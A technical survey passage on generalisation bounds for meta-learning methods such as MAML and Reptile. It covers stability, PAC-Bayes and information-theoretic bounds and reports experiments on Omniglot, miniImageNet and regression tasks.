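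Samples can also affect the constants. Al-Shedivat and colleagues note that L′ and the smoothness of the outer objective depend on the support sets, and larger sets probably make that objective better behaved. They suggest that n and m are therefore multiplied together in MAML's bound, so that enough tasks can perhaps compensate for small support sets. Even with no gap, the loss on new tasks stays high if K samples are too few to adapt well.

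The experimental evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained MAML on 1,000 sine-wave tasks and varied the number of samples per task. As the number of samples grew, the gap fell quickly with leave-one-out training but not with support/query training. With few samples, the gap was much smaller with support/query training. Al-Shedivat and colleagues measured accuracy instead of the gap. They found that larger support sets consistently improved MAML's accuracy when the number of tasks was fixed.

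### Experiments with a fixed number of labels

If labels are expensive, researchers have to choose between labelling more tasks and labelling more samples per task. Al-Shedivat and colleagues fixed the total number of labels at 300,000 and built five-class tasks with one, three or five support images per class, so larger support sets meant fewer tasks. They used miniImageNet and Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, and ran every experiment three times.

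MAML performed best with many small tasks and Reptile with fewer, larger ones, as the two bounds suggest. Even when the number of tasks was unlimited, Reptile improved with larger support sets, which is consistent with a 1/n term that adding tasks does not remove.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for several label budgets, with labels chosen at random. For the limited budgets, the accuracy shown is for the best of the three support sizes in training.

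| Test | Method | 30,000 labels | 300,000 labels | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 1 image per class | MAML | 83.3 | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| | Reptile | 73.3 | 76.8 | 94.9 |
| miniImageNet, 1 image per class | MAML | 44.2 | 45.4 | 48.7 |
| | Reptile | 38.5 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| miniImageNet, 5 images per class | MAML | 56.8 | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| | Reptile | 55.4 | 56.7 | 61.9 |

On Omniglot tasks with one image per class, MAML's lead over Reptile is 15 points with 300,000 labels but only 3.4 with unlimited labels. Comparisons that keep generating new tasks, typically more than 10 million, hide most of this difference. Similarly, MAML and prototypical networks had nearly identical results on Omniglot with unlimited tasks, but with fewer tasks MAML was better with one image per class and prototypical networks were better with five.

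Reptile did better than MAML in one of two tests on a third dataset, federated EMNIST, reversing their earlier order. Each task is to recognise one person's handwritten characters from 62 classes. With five support images per class at test time and a budget of 10,000 labels, Reptile reached 78.1% and MAML 68.3%. At 100,000 labels, the figures were 87.1% and 82.5%. Al-Shedivat and colleagues attribute Reptile's lead to the larger query sets in this dataset, because Reptile can use the query labels for adaptation while MAML holds them out. With one support image per class, MAML was ahead at every budget.

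The model could also select which support images to label, favouring varied images it was uncertain about. On one-image Omniglot tasks, this raised MAML's accuracy from 91.8% to 93.6% with 300,000 labels, but lowered it from 83.3% to 79.6% with 30,000.

### Seven million tasks from 64 classes

In the 1/√m bound, m is the number of independent tasks. The 64 training classes of miniImageNet can form 7,624,512 five-class tasks, but each class appears in about 600,000 of them. Two random tasks share at least one class about a third of the time, and at most 12 tasks can be formed without reusing a class.

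Tasks that share classes can give a much weaker guarantee than the same number of independent tasks. Suppose that the 64 classes are independent draws from a wider population of classes, that the loss is between 0 and 1, and that the initialisation is fixed in advance, so that stability plays no role. With 7,624,512 independent tasks, the average training loss would, with 95% probability, understate the transfer risk by at most 0.0004. If the tasks are instead all combinations of the 64 classes, an inequality due to Hoeffding gives a bound of only 0.35, the same as for 12 independent tasks. The actual error may be much smaller, but the number of combinations does not guarantee that it is.

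Chen and colleagues found that the gap between training and test error on miniImageNet approached zero after a few thousand tasks. Their theorem cannot explain this result because it assumes independent tasks, and the miniImageNet tasks are not independent. Limiting the number of combinations, as in the label-budget experiments, does not make the tasks independent. Federated EMNIST comes closer to meeting this assumption because each task contains a different person's handwriting. It uses 3,000 people for training and 200 for the final test.

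### When the rate improves to 1/m

The gap usually can't shrink faster than 1/√m. Even for an initialisation fixed in advance, the training loss is an average over m random tasks, which typically differs from its expected value by order 1/√m. The excess risk, which compares the learned solution with the best one, can shrink faster. Both solutions are evaluated on the same training tasks, so much of the variation from unusually easy or hard tasks cancels in the comparison.

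With squared error, the cancellation can be strong enough to give a rate of 1/m. Let r be the excess risk, and suppose it equals the expected squared distance between the learned predictions and the best possible ones. When r is small, the two sets of predictions are close, and so are their losses on most tasks. If predictions are bounded, the variance of the difference in loss is at most a constant times r, so the average difference over m tasks fluctuates by about √(r/m). The learned solution fits the training tasks at least as well as the best one does, so r can't be much larger than this fluctuation. Solving r ≤ √(r/m) gives r ≤ 1/m, apart from constants and a factor for the size of the model.

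Baxter's theorem has similar exceptions. The number of tasks required falls from order 1/ε² to 1/ε if the training loss is always zero, or if the loss is squared error and every hypothesis space is convex, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of its hypotheses.

*Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) proves a bound of this faster kind for neural networks. Each task is to estimate the unknown parameters of a statistical model from K observations. A computer simulates the tasks by drawing the parameters at random and then generating the observations, so the tasks are independent by construction. The network takes all K observations as input and outputs an estimate. Because training uses squared error, the network's excess risk equals the expected squared distance between its estimate and the best possible one, which is the mean of the parameters given the observations.

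For a network with W trainable parameters, the error due to a limited number of tasks is of order W ln(m)/m, up to factors that depend on K. Separate terms cover imperfect optimisation, the limits of what the network can represent, and the difference between the best estimate and the classical maximum likelihood estimate. The number of tasks needed to match the classical estimate's accuracy for large K grows at most polynomially with K, and nearly in proportion to K for especially smooth models. The guarantee for the trained network holds on average over the task distribution, so errors may be larger for parameter values that are rare in training.

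The network in this result infers the answer directly, without gradient steps, so the rate does not carry over to MAML. MAML's predictions must be reachable from one shared w in a few gradient steps, which may exclude the best possible predictions. Two initialisations can then have almost the same transfer risk but do well on different tasks, so the difference between their losses varies widely from task to task and the cancellation behind the 1/m rate fails. The cancellation does occur in the one-parameter example, where the excess risk is proportional to the squared distance from a single best initialisation.

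## A bound for MAML that counts tasks and samples, and its extension to a different task

The bounds of order 1/√m treat each task, with all its samples, as a single unit, so the number of samples n does not appear in them. Fallah and colleagues use smaller units and obtain a bound for recurring tasks that shrinks as m and n grow. They extend this bound to an unseen task from any environment by adding a term for the distance between that task's data and the training data.

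### The assumptions about the loss

The theorems apply to losses shaped like a smooth bowl. For every sample z, the loss ℓ(w, z) must have four properties:

- It is μ-strongly convex, so its curvature is at least μ in every direction.
- It is L-smooth, so its curvature is at most L.
- Its gradient is never longer than G.
- Its Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, so moving the parameters changes the curvature by at most ρ times the distance moved.

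The adaptation step must also be small, with α ≤ 1/(2L) and α ≤ μ/(8ρG). A quadratic loss has constant curvature, so ρ is 0 and only the first limit applies. In the one-parameter example the curvature is 1, so the limit is ½, which is the step size used there.

A strongly convex loss can have a bounded gradient only in a limited region. The gradients at two points differ by at least μ times the distance between the points and at most 2G, so the region can be at most 2G/μ wide. If an update takes w outside this region, the version of MAML in the theorems moves it back to the nearest point inside.

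The limit on α is necessary because a convex loss can stop being convex after adaptation. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, give the example of the loss 1/w for positive w. One adaptation step turns it into w²/(w³ + α), which rises until w³ = 2α and then falls. Under the conditions above, the loss after adaptation remains strongly convex, with constant μ/8, so the outer loop's objective has a single minimum.

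### Replacing K + 1 samples instead of a whole task

Each training task has n support samples and n query samples, and the measured loss F(w) averages over every choice of K support samples and one query sample. Fallah and colleagues therefore consider replacing K support samples and one query sample of a single task. They call meta-training (γ, K)-uniformly stable if this replacement changes the loss after adaptation by at most γ, for any K samples used to adapt the model and any sample used to evaluate it. Because MAML picks its batches at random, γ limits the average change over those choices.

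Their first theorem states that the expected generalisation error on recurring tasks is then at most γ if the order of the samples does not matter. The proof follows the first step of Maurer's argument, but it swaps K + 1 stored samples for fresh ones from the same task instead of replacing a whole task.

The stored and fresh samples must come from the same distribution. A new task has its own distribution, so a proof for new tasks must still swap whole tasks.

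The second theorem gives the value of γ for MAML:

γ is of order G²(1 + αLK)/(mnμ)

The proof compares two meta-training runs that use the same random choices, on datasets that differ only in the K + 1 replaced samples.

1. *How often the difference matters.* Each round uses r of the m tasks, with K support samples and b query samples from each. The replaced query sample appears br/(mn) times per round on average, and the K replaced support samples appear K²r/(mn) times in total.
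2. *How far it pushes the runs apart.* A query sample has a weight of 1/(rb) in the update. A support sample has a weight of 1/(rK) and acts only through the adaptation step, which contributes a factor αL. With an outer step size β, one round adds at most 8βG(1 + αLK)/(mn) to the expected distance between the runs.
3. *What pulls them together.* Because the objective is strongly convex, each round also removes a fraction of about βμ/8 of the existing distance. The expected distance therefore never exceeds about 64G(1 + αLK)/(mnμ), however many rounds there are.
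4. *The effect on the loss.* Moving the initialisation changes the loss after adaptation by at most 4G times the distance moved, which gives the stated order with a constant in the hundreds.

If the two datasets differed in a whole task, all of that task's samples would push the runs apart in every round that used it. A round uses the task with probability r/m and gives it a weight of 1/r in the update, so the expected push per round would be of order βG/m, without the factor 1/n. This is why the stability notion of Chen and colleagues gives only 1/m for the same losses.

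Adding the training error gives a bound on the test error. After T rounds, the average of the iterates has an expected excess loss on recurring tasks of order

(G²/μ) [(log T + L/μ)/T + (1 + αLK)/(mn)]

The first part becomes as small as the second after about mnL/μ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 tasks of 100 samples each, that is 10,000 L/μ rounds.

Lower bounds for strongly convex problems show that no method can improve on 1/(mn) in general, so the rate is the best possible when K is small, but the bound is looser when K is large. In the one-parameter example, the learned initialisation does not depend on K, so in that case the factor K in the bound comes from the proof and not from MAML. Fallah and colleagues also derive a version in which the part that depends on K is at most of order αG²/√K, but they do not know whether this version is tight.

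The rate was tested on linear regression with ten inputs, K = 5 and 20,000 rounds of meta-training. On recurring tasks, the test error fell as either m or n increased.

### The distance to an unseen task

Let pᵢ be the data distribution of training task i, p* that of the unseen task, and p̄ the equal mixture of all the training distributions. The total variation distance d(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. If the loss before adaptation is at most M, the third theorem states that for every initialisation w, the loss after adaptation on the unseen task differs from the average on the training tasks, Rₘ(w), by at most

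D = 4αG² · (1/m) Σᵢ d(p*, pᵢ) + (M + 2αG²) · d(p*, p̄)

The first term arises because the support samples the model adapts to come from a different distribution, and the second because the query samples do too.

Comparing all K + 1 samples at once would give a bound that gets worse with more adaptation data, because the distance between two sets of K + 1 samples can be nearly K + 1 times the distance between single samples. Fallah and colleagues avoid this with a coupling, a way of drawing the two sets together. They pair each support sample from the unseen task with one from training task i, so that the two differ with probability d(p*, pᵢ). On average, K·d(p*, pᵢ) of the pairs differ. Each differing pair changes the average gradient by at most 2G/K, the adapted parameters by at most 2αG/K, and the loss by at most 4αG²/K. Multiplying the bound on the loss by the average number of differing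 pairs cancels K, so together these pairs change the loss by at most 4αG²·d(p*, pᵢ) on average.

The loss on the query sample after adaptation lies between 0 and M + 2αG². Changing the sample's distribution from p̄ to p* therefore changes the expected loss by at most M + 2αG² times the distance between the two distributions.

If a learned initialisation has an expected excess loss of at most ε on recurring tasks, its expected excess loss on the unseen task is at most ε + 2D. The bound includes D twice because the initialisation's own loss and the best achievable loss can each change by up to D. Fallah and colleagues also consider a mixture of recurring and unseen tasks. If the unseen task appears with probability π, and each training task is equally likely otherwise, the expected loss differs from Rₘ(w) by at most πD.

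### Three tests of the distance

Fallah and colleagues do not calculate D for particular distributions, but three simple cases show what it measures.

If all tasks have the same distribution, every distance is zero and so is D. The bound for recurring tasks then applies unchanged.

Suppose all training tasks have normally distributed samples with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unseen task has mean 1 and the same variance. The distance between the two distributions is 0.38, so D = 0.38(M + 6αG²). The loss of the one-parameter example is unbounded on normal samples, but limiting the samples and w to the range from −4 to 5 gives G = 9 and M = 40.5 and barely changes the distance. At α = ½, D is about 109, more than twice the largest possible loss. For an initialisation at 0, the loss actually increases by only 0.125.

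If the unseen task's distribution does not overlap with any training distribution, every distance is 1 and D = M + 6αG². This exceeds M + 2αG², the upper limit on the loss after adaptation, so the bound provides no information. A bound based on KL divergence, another measure of how distributions differ, would be infinite here. Non-overlapping data are common in few-shot classification. For example, two miniImageNet tasks with no class in common share no images.

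Total variation measures how often samples from two tasks differ, regardless of how much the difference matters to the model. Two tasks with entirely different images may still need nearly the same features. For MAML to succeed, Hoppmann and Scholz instead require the tasks' best parameters to be close enough together that a few gradient steps from one initialisation come near each of them. Fallah and colleagues see a link between the two kinds of closeness, citing experiments by Guiroy, Verma and Pal (2019) in which MAML generalised better when its adaptation paths on different tasks were more alike.

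### Why more training tasks do not make D vanish

Suppose the training tasks and the unseen task are drawn independently from one environment. The expected distance to the unseen task is then the same for every training task, so averaging over more of them does not reduce it. In the one-parameter example with τ = σ = 1, this expected distance is 0.39 for any number of training tasks. The distance to the mixture does shrink, but only from 0.39 with one training task to about 0.31 with an unlimited number. The theorem therefore does not imply that enough training tasks ensure success on a new one.

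Some of this remaining distance is real, because a new task may be harder or easier than the average training task, however many tasks there are. The harder and easier tasks offset each other in the transfer risk, but not in D, which bounds the size of each difference regardless of sign. A proof that the gap shrinks with m has to use the independence of the tasks, as Maurer's stability argument does.

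The regression experiment also tested unseen tasks. When the new task came from the same random process as the training tasks, the error fell as the number of training tasks, m, grew, but increasing the number of samples per task, n, hardly helped. Fallah and colleagues attribute the fall to a smaller average distance between the new task and the training tasks, but for independent draws that distance does not shrink on average. The error more likely fell because more tasks give a better estimate of the environment's best initialisation, as in the one-parameter example. When the training tasks' regression weights were all positive and the new task's were all negative, the error stayed high for every m and n.

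### Two objections

Deep networks do not have convex losses, so the 1/(mn) theorem does not apply to them. Fallah and colleagues acknowledge this and explain why their method is hard to extend. Without convexity, the updates are not guaranteed to bring the two runs back together, and a useful stability bound requires outer steps that shrink like 1/t. Leaving out constants, gradient descent with such steps may need e^(1/ε²) rounds to reach a point where the gradient is smaller than ε, compared with 1/ε² for a constant step. At ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁴³ rounds against 100. They add that similar bounds should hold without strong convexity if the loss is convex before and after adaptation.

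The objection does not affect D in the same way, because the proof of the third theorem uses the limits on the loss, its gradient and its curvature, but not its convexity. The theorem therefore also holds for a non-convex loss that satisfies those limits, although D is likely to be very large for a deep network.

Later work has partly relaxed the convexity assumption. Wang and Arora (2024), in *On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning*, study a proximal method, which adapts by minimising the task's loss plus a penalty for moving away from w. For convex losses and new tasks from the same environment, they prove a bound of order 1/m + 1/n on the expected gap. The 1/n term arises because this method, like Reptile, evaluates a model on the samples it has adapted to. With a strong enough penalty and small enough steps, a similar bound holds for weakly convex losses, which become convex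 when a quadratic term is added and include the losses of certain two-layer networks.

For a single training run, Wang and Arora add only a term of order 1/√(mn). This is too small when tasks differ, because the average loss on m random tasks fluctuates by order 1/√m even for a fixed initialisation.

*On the Stability and Generalization of Meta-Learning: the Impact of Inner-Levels* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers convex and non-convex losses and examines how the number of adaptation steps, Q, affects the generalisation bound. When adaptation uses gradient descent on a convex loss, one term of the bound grows in proportion to TQ/(mn), where T is the number of outer rounds, and another shrinks as Q increases. With proximal adaptation, more steps only reduce the bound.

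The other objection is that nobody can calculate D before the unseen task arrives, and estimating it afterwards from K samples is hardly easier. Two finite samples from the same continuous distribution share no points, so comparing the raw samples gives a distance of 1 even when the true distance is 0. Fallah and colleagues offer no way to estimate D, but they suggest how to use rough knowledge of the test task, such as which training tasks it will resemble.

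### Giving more weight to similar tasks

If some training tasks resemble the expected test task, the outer loop can give them more weight. With weights qᵢ that sum to 1, the average distance in D becomes Σᵢ qᵢ d(p*, pᵢ), and the mixture p̄ becomes Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ. Fallah and colleagues state the coefficient of the first term as 12αG² for the weighted bound, but their proof gives 4αG² for any weights. With two training tasks at distances of 0.1 and 0.9 from the test task, equal weights give an average distance of 0.5, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce it to 0.18.

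Unequal weights also make the initialisation depend on less data. In the one-parameter example, the error from sampling noise is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the two-task case, this sum rises from 0.5 to 0.82, which is what equal weights would give with only about 1.2 tasks. Reweighting is therefore most useful when each of the similar tasks has many samples.

A learner can also find weights by checking which ones lower the loss on a small trusted dataset. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method in very wide networks, where the weights apply to individual examples, some of them mislabelled. At first the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0. Once the network fits the trusted data almost perfectly, the signal that guides the weights fades, and mislabelled examples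 can regain weight. Task weights learned from a few samples of a test task might drift for the same reason, though the analysis does not cover task weights.

### Minimising the worst loss

When the direction of the shift is unknown, another option is to prepare for the least favourable mix of training tasks. Collins and colleagues do this with task-robust MAML. They divide the few-shot tasks into groups, such as all character-recognition tasks from one alphabet, and minimise the loss after adaptation on the worst group instead of the average over all tasks. (They call each group a "task".) If Fᵢ(w) is the measured loss on group i, the objective is

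minimise over w: maxᵢ Fᵢ(w) = max over q: Σᵢ qᵢFᵢ(w)

The two maxima are equal because the worst weights q put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In each round, the algorithm takes a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss, then increases the weights of high-loss groups relative to the others. The extra computation is small when there are few groups.

A variation on the one-parameter example shows how the robust objective trades a higher average loss for a lower worst-case loss. Suppose nine groups have their centre at 0 and one has it at 1, with α = ½ and no noise. MAML gives w = 0.1, with a loss of 0.101 on the rare group and 0.011 on average. The robust objective is minimised at w = 0.5, where every group has a loss of 0.031. This is almost three times MAML's average loss on the original mix, but less than a third of MAML's loss if all test tasks come from the rare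 group.

Collins and colleagues bound the loss on a new group that is a mixture of training groups. Their bound is the lowest achievable worst-group training loss, plus terms that shrink as the number of training tasks per group grows. Unlike Fallah and colleagues' bound, it has no distance term, because each task in the mixture comes entirely from one training group, whereas the mixtures p̄ in D combine samples from different tasks.

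Their experiments go beyond what this theorem covers. In one, the tasks are sine waves, grouped by narrow ranges of amplitude. Training used 95 groups with small amplitudes and five with large ones, while the test used 490 groups over the whole range. The test groups with intermediate amplitudes are not mixtures of the training groups. With five adaptation samples, MAML had a squared error of 3.89 on its worst group and 1.02 on average, compared with 2.82 and 1.09 for the robust version.

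The other experiment used 25 Omniglot alphabets for training and 20 new ones for testing, and all the characters in a task came from one alphabet. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the new alphabets.

| Task | Mean, MAML | Mean, robust | Worst alphabet, MAML | Worst alphabet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 classes, 1 image each | 93.5 | 93.1 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| 20 classes, 1 image each | 67.6 | 74.3 | 49.7 | 58.4 |
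| 20 classes, 5 images each | 80.0 | 87.6 | 67.9 | 78.2 |

The improvement in the mean for 20 classes may come partly from how often each method trained on each alphabet. MAML chose each alphabet in proportion to the number of possible tasks it contains, which heavily favours large alphabets when a task has 20 classes. The robust version sampled all alphabets equally often before applying its weights. Ordinary MAML with equal sampling might achieve some of the same improvement.

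A single very hard or mislabelled group can dominate the worst-case objective. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) instead minimises the risk over the worst part of the task distribution, not just the worst task. Its guarantee for MAML also covers only new tasks whose distributions are mixtures of the training distributions.

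## Whether the bounds are informative for large neural networks

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest possible loss. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does, a bound of 1 or more holds for every initialisation and so provides no information about the learned one. A bound below 1 can still be too weak to be useful, since guessing among five equally likely classes already gives an error rate of 0.8. Finding out whether a bound is informative for a particular network requires computing its value. When Farid and Majumdar reviewed the theory in 2021, none of the earlier meta-learning papers they discussed reported such values.

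### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a learner that produces a probability distribution over initialisations instead of a single w. Before meta-training, the researcher fixes a prior distribution P₀. Meta-training turns P₀ into a distribution P, from which the learner draws an initialisation for each new task. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P has moved from the prior. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s².

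Farid and Majumdar prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every P satisfies

transfer risk ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m/δ))/(2m)] + β

The square root is the penalty for the limited number of tasks, and β is the penalty for the limited number of samples. As in Maurer's theorem, β is the stability of adaptation, but here one of the K samples is replaced instead of deleted. The proof first treats each task's dataset as a single draw, which bounds adapted models' loss on their own support samples in a new task. Stability then limits how much higher the loss can be on fresh samples. If each training task also has V validation samples, the β penalty shrinks to βK/(K + V).

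Comparing two probabilities explains the form of the task penalty. For one initialisation fixed in advance, the probability that its average loss on m independent tasks falls at least ε below its transfer risk is at most e^(−2mε²). A learner that moves its distribution over initialisations by a given KL divergence can, roughly, favour initialisations that look good through a coincidence of probability e^(−KL). Setting the two probabilities equal gives ε = √(KL/(2m)).

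With δ = 0.01, keeping this penalty below 0.1 requires a KL divergence below about 11 with 1,000 tasks, or about 190 with 10,000. Large networks easily exceed these limits. For example, if meta-training moves each of 100,000 weights by only a fifth of its standard deviation, the divergence is 2,000. The penalty alone is then 1.0 with 1,000 tasks, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100,000 tasks.

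Older bounds, such as the one behind Amit and Meir's MLAP, use a PAC-Bayes penalty for the samples as well. They require a distribution over distributions of parameters and a separate bound for each training task, which makes them hard to compute and potentially loose.

### Computed bounds and measured losses

Farid and Majumdar's method, PAC-BUS, minimises their bound. They compared it with three other methods on two problems. In the first, each task is to learn from ten labelled points which points of a disc lie inside an unknown circle. They used 500 tasks to choose the prior and 10,000 for meta-training. In the second, each task is to match sentences to four Wikipedia articles. The model is a logistic regression on word vectors, and they used 100 tasks to choose the prior and 1,000 for meta-training.

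| Problem | Method | Bound | Measured test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | PAC-BUS | 0.221 | 0.166 |
| | MR-MAML | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| | MLAP | 1.054 | 0.165 |
| Wikipedia, 1 sentence per article | PAC-BUS | 0.500 | 0.392 |
| | FLI-Batch | 0.664 | 0.409 |
| | MR-MAML | 0.740 | 0.392 |
| Wikipedia, 5 sentences per article | PAC-BUS | 0.510 | 0.390 |
| | FLI-Batch | 0.634 | 0.410 |
| | MR-MAML | 0.728 | 0.388 |

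The loss is a form of cross-entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so these figures are not error rates. PAC-BUS classified 59.9% of the Wikipedia sentences correctly with one example per article and 71.2% with five. Its bound was slightly higher with five examples, probably because the tuned adaptation took more and larger steps, which increases the stability penalty.

The circle problem shows this effect more strongly. In a rougher calculation with adaptation steps of size 0.3, one step gave a bound of 0.188 and a test loss of 0.145. Ten steps lowered the test loss to 0.126 but raised the bound to 1.16. A practitioner who used the bound to choose between them would therefore have picked one step, which had the higher test loss.

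The Wikipedia guarantee also assumes that the tasks are independent. The 1,000 training tasks share 625 articles, so each article appears in about six of them, and the test tasks use different articles. The first problem meets this assumption better because each task has a newly drawn circle.

The bound was vacuous on Omniglot, which needs a convolutional network with many more weights. Farid and Majumdar attribute this partly to the larger KL divergence. They kept the two penalties only as reweighted terms in the training loss, where they help prevent memorisation. Computing a bound is also slow because it requires many draws from the distribution over initialisations. For the circles, it took about three days, while training took less than an hour.

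### Mutual information between parameters and data

Another family of bounds depends on how much information the learned parameters contain about the training data. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if the two are independent. Parameters that are independent of the training data cannot overfit it, so their expected generalisation gap is zero.

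Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, compare two ways of training. In joint training, the same n samples per task serve to adapt the model and to score it, as in Reptile. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound on the expected gap is

√[I(w, w₁′, …, wₘ′; S)/(2mn)]

where S is all the training data and wᵢ′ are the adapted parameters for task i. The information splits into a part for the initialisation and one part for each task. As the number of tasks grows, the share of the first part vanishes but the average of the others remains, like the 1/n term in the stability bound for Reptile.

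With separate support and query sets, the bound depends only on how much information the parameters contain about the query sets, given the support sets, and the number of query samples replaces n. MAML's adaptation does not use the query set, so the adapted parameters contain no information about it beyond what w contains. The terms for the individual tasks should therefore be zero. Chen and colleagues' computed bounds still include such a term, and on Omniglot it was the larger of the bound's two terms.

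The factor 1/(mn) is a problem for new tasks because it assumes that all mn samples are independent, but the n samples from each task share that task. Suppose a learner stores a list of its training tasks, solves every task on the list perfectly and fails on all others. With a million possible tasks, 1,000 training tasks and 100 samples per task, the list contains at most about 13,800 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits). The joint-training formula then gives a bound of 0.26, but the true gap is almost 1. The formula is valid for recurring tasks, but for new tasks the information about which tasks occurred must be divided by m alone.

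To compute values for their bound, Chen and colleagues added random noise to every gradient step. Without noise, the data can sometimes be recovered exactly from continuous parameters, in which case the mutual information is infinite. With noise, the information each step reveals about the data depends on how much the gradient differs between two batches. Older bounds use the length of the gradient instead, which is usually much larger. The table shows values from near the end of training. The synthetic problem has 20,000 training tasks, each of which is to estimate the centre of a two-dimensional cloud of points. The sample counts for Omniglot are per class.

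| Problem | Support / query samples | Observed gap | Bound from gradient differences | Bound from gradient lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 15 / 1 | 0.167 | 0.547 | 39.7 |
| | 8 / 8 | 0.158 | 0.742 | 14.0 |
| | 1 / 15 | 0.192 | 2.149 | 10.4 |
| Omniglot | 15 / 1 | 0.042 | 0.585 | 1.69 |
| | 8 / 8 | 0.017 | 0.280 | 0.72 |
| | 1 / 15 | 0.033 | 1.025 | 1.05 |

The new bounds are much tighter on the synthetic problem. On Omniglot with eight support and eight query images, the bound rose from 0.109 to 0.280 during training because every step adds to it. The observed gap fluctuated without a clear trend.

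The Omniglot figures should not count as guarantees. Chen and colleagues set m, the number of training tasks, to the number of ways to choose five of 1,200 characters, which is about 20 trillion. But they trained for 2,000 rounds of 32 tasks, so they used at most 64,000 of these, and at most 240 tasks can be chosen so that no two share a character. Because the bound is proportional to 1/√m, setting m to 64,000 would make it about 18,000 times larger if nothing else changed.

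### Bounds that use only the losses

Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues (2020) removed the problem of infinite information in *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning*. They take 2m tasks with 2n samples each and choose half of the tasks and half of the samples at random for training. The conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much the learner's output reveals about these choices to someone who has all the data. Each choice is between two equally likely options, so it contains at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information, and the total is finite even for ordinary MAML without noise.

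*Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) replaces the parameters with the losses they produce. A few losses contain no more information than millions of parameters, and that information is much easier to estimate. If the training loss is zero, the expected loss on new tasks is at most 4 − 4e^(−I), where I is the average information the losses contain about the choice of a task and a sample. I is at most 1.39 nats, and the bound is below 1 only if I is below 0.29 nats.

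This approach can detect the learner that stores a list of tasks, because the learner's losses are enough to identify exactly which tasks it trained on. Hellström and Durisi's bound for individual samples then gives 1.18, which is vacuous but correct. They also derive a simpler version that divides the total information by mn. With 100 samples per task, this version gives 0.12 for this learner, even though the learner's loss on new tasks is 1.

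Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*, go further and reduce the losses to single differences between them. They computed bounds for small networks on synthetic data and MNIST (handwritten digits), and for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a large image network, on CIFAR-10. The bounds followed the measured gap closely and were tighter than Hellström and Durisi's. However, each class counted as a task, and both image datasets have only ten classes, so these experiments are weak evidence about learning from thousands of few-shot tasks.

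Computing such a bound also requires the losses on the tasks and samples left out of training, and anyone who has those can measure the test loss directly. The computed values are therefore useful for checking a theory but can't replace a test set.

### When there are more parameters than data

A vacuous bound does not imply that a network generalises badly. Linear models show why, because their excess risk can stay small even when they have far more parameters than training samples and fit every label exactly. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Lisha Chen, Songtao Lu and Tianyi Chen studied it for MAML in *Understanding Benign Overfitting in Gradient-Based Meta Learning*, published in 2022. In the same year, Yu Huang, Yingbin Liang and Longbo Huang proved upper and lower bounds for linear MAML trained with stochastic gradient descent. The excess transfer risk has three parts:

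- The bias comes from directions of w that the training data do not determine, so that w stays near its starting value there.
- The within-task variance comes from noise in the labels.
- The cross-task variance comes from differences between the training tasks' own best parameters.

A small example, which is not from either paper, shows the size of each part. Every input has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, and p weak features, which do not affect the label and have variances that add up to 10. The strong feature's coefficient differs between tasks, with mean 1 and variance 1, and the label noise also has variance 1. Adaptation takes one step of size ½ with unlimited support data, which halves the error in the strong coefficient and hardly changes the weak ones. Each task has ten query samples, and the outer loop starts from zero and continues until it fits every query sample exactly.

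The best initialisation has an expected squared error of 1.25 on new tasks. The table gives the approximate excess over this value.

| Tasks | Weak features | Bias | Within-task variance | Cross-task variance | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.111 | 0.028 | 0.139 |

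Fitting the data perfectly doubles the error with 2,000 weak features but does almost no harm with 100,000, because the memorised noise then spreads over so many weak directions that it barely affects the prediction for a new input. A bound that counted parameters would be useless in the 100,000-feature case, which has 100,001 parameters and 1,000 query samples.

Using ten times as many tasks makes the result worse in this example, as it can in Bernacchia's regressions, because the extra tasks add noise to memorise. The excess starts to fall again once there are clearly more samples than parameters.

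Bernacchia found that a negative training step works best in such regressions. The reason is easiest to see when all features have equal variance and the support data are unlimited. A training step of size α then multiplies the signal in every direction by 1 − α and leaves the label noise unchanged. With α = −½, the signal is 1.5 times as large, so the noise has less effect.

However, the result depends on the features. In the example with 100 tasks and 100,000 weak features, a negative step enlarges the differences between tasks, which the model then memorises using the weak features. The excess is 0.017 with a training step of ½, 0.023 with no step and 0.035 with a step of −½.

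### Computed bounds from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers use bounds mainly to design or justify a training method. *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2025) combines PAC-Bayes and uniform stability to argue that its variant of MAML has a smaller bound than an earlier variant, SharpMAML. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on a loss that resembles its bound but includes extra terms that are not in the theorem. Some of its experiments also weight the data more heavily than the theorem allows.

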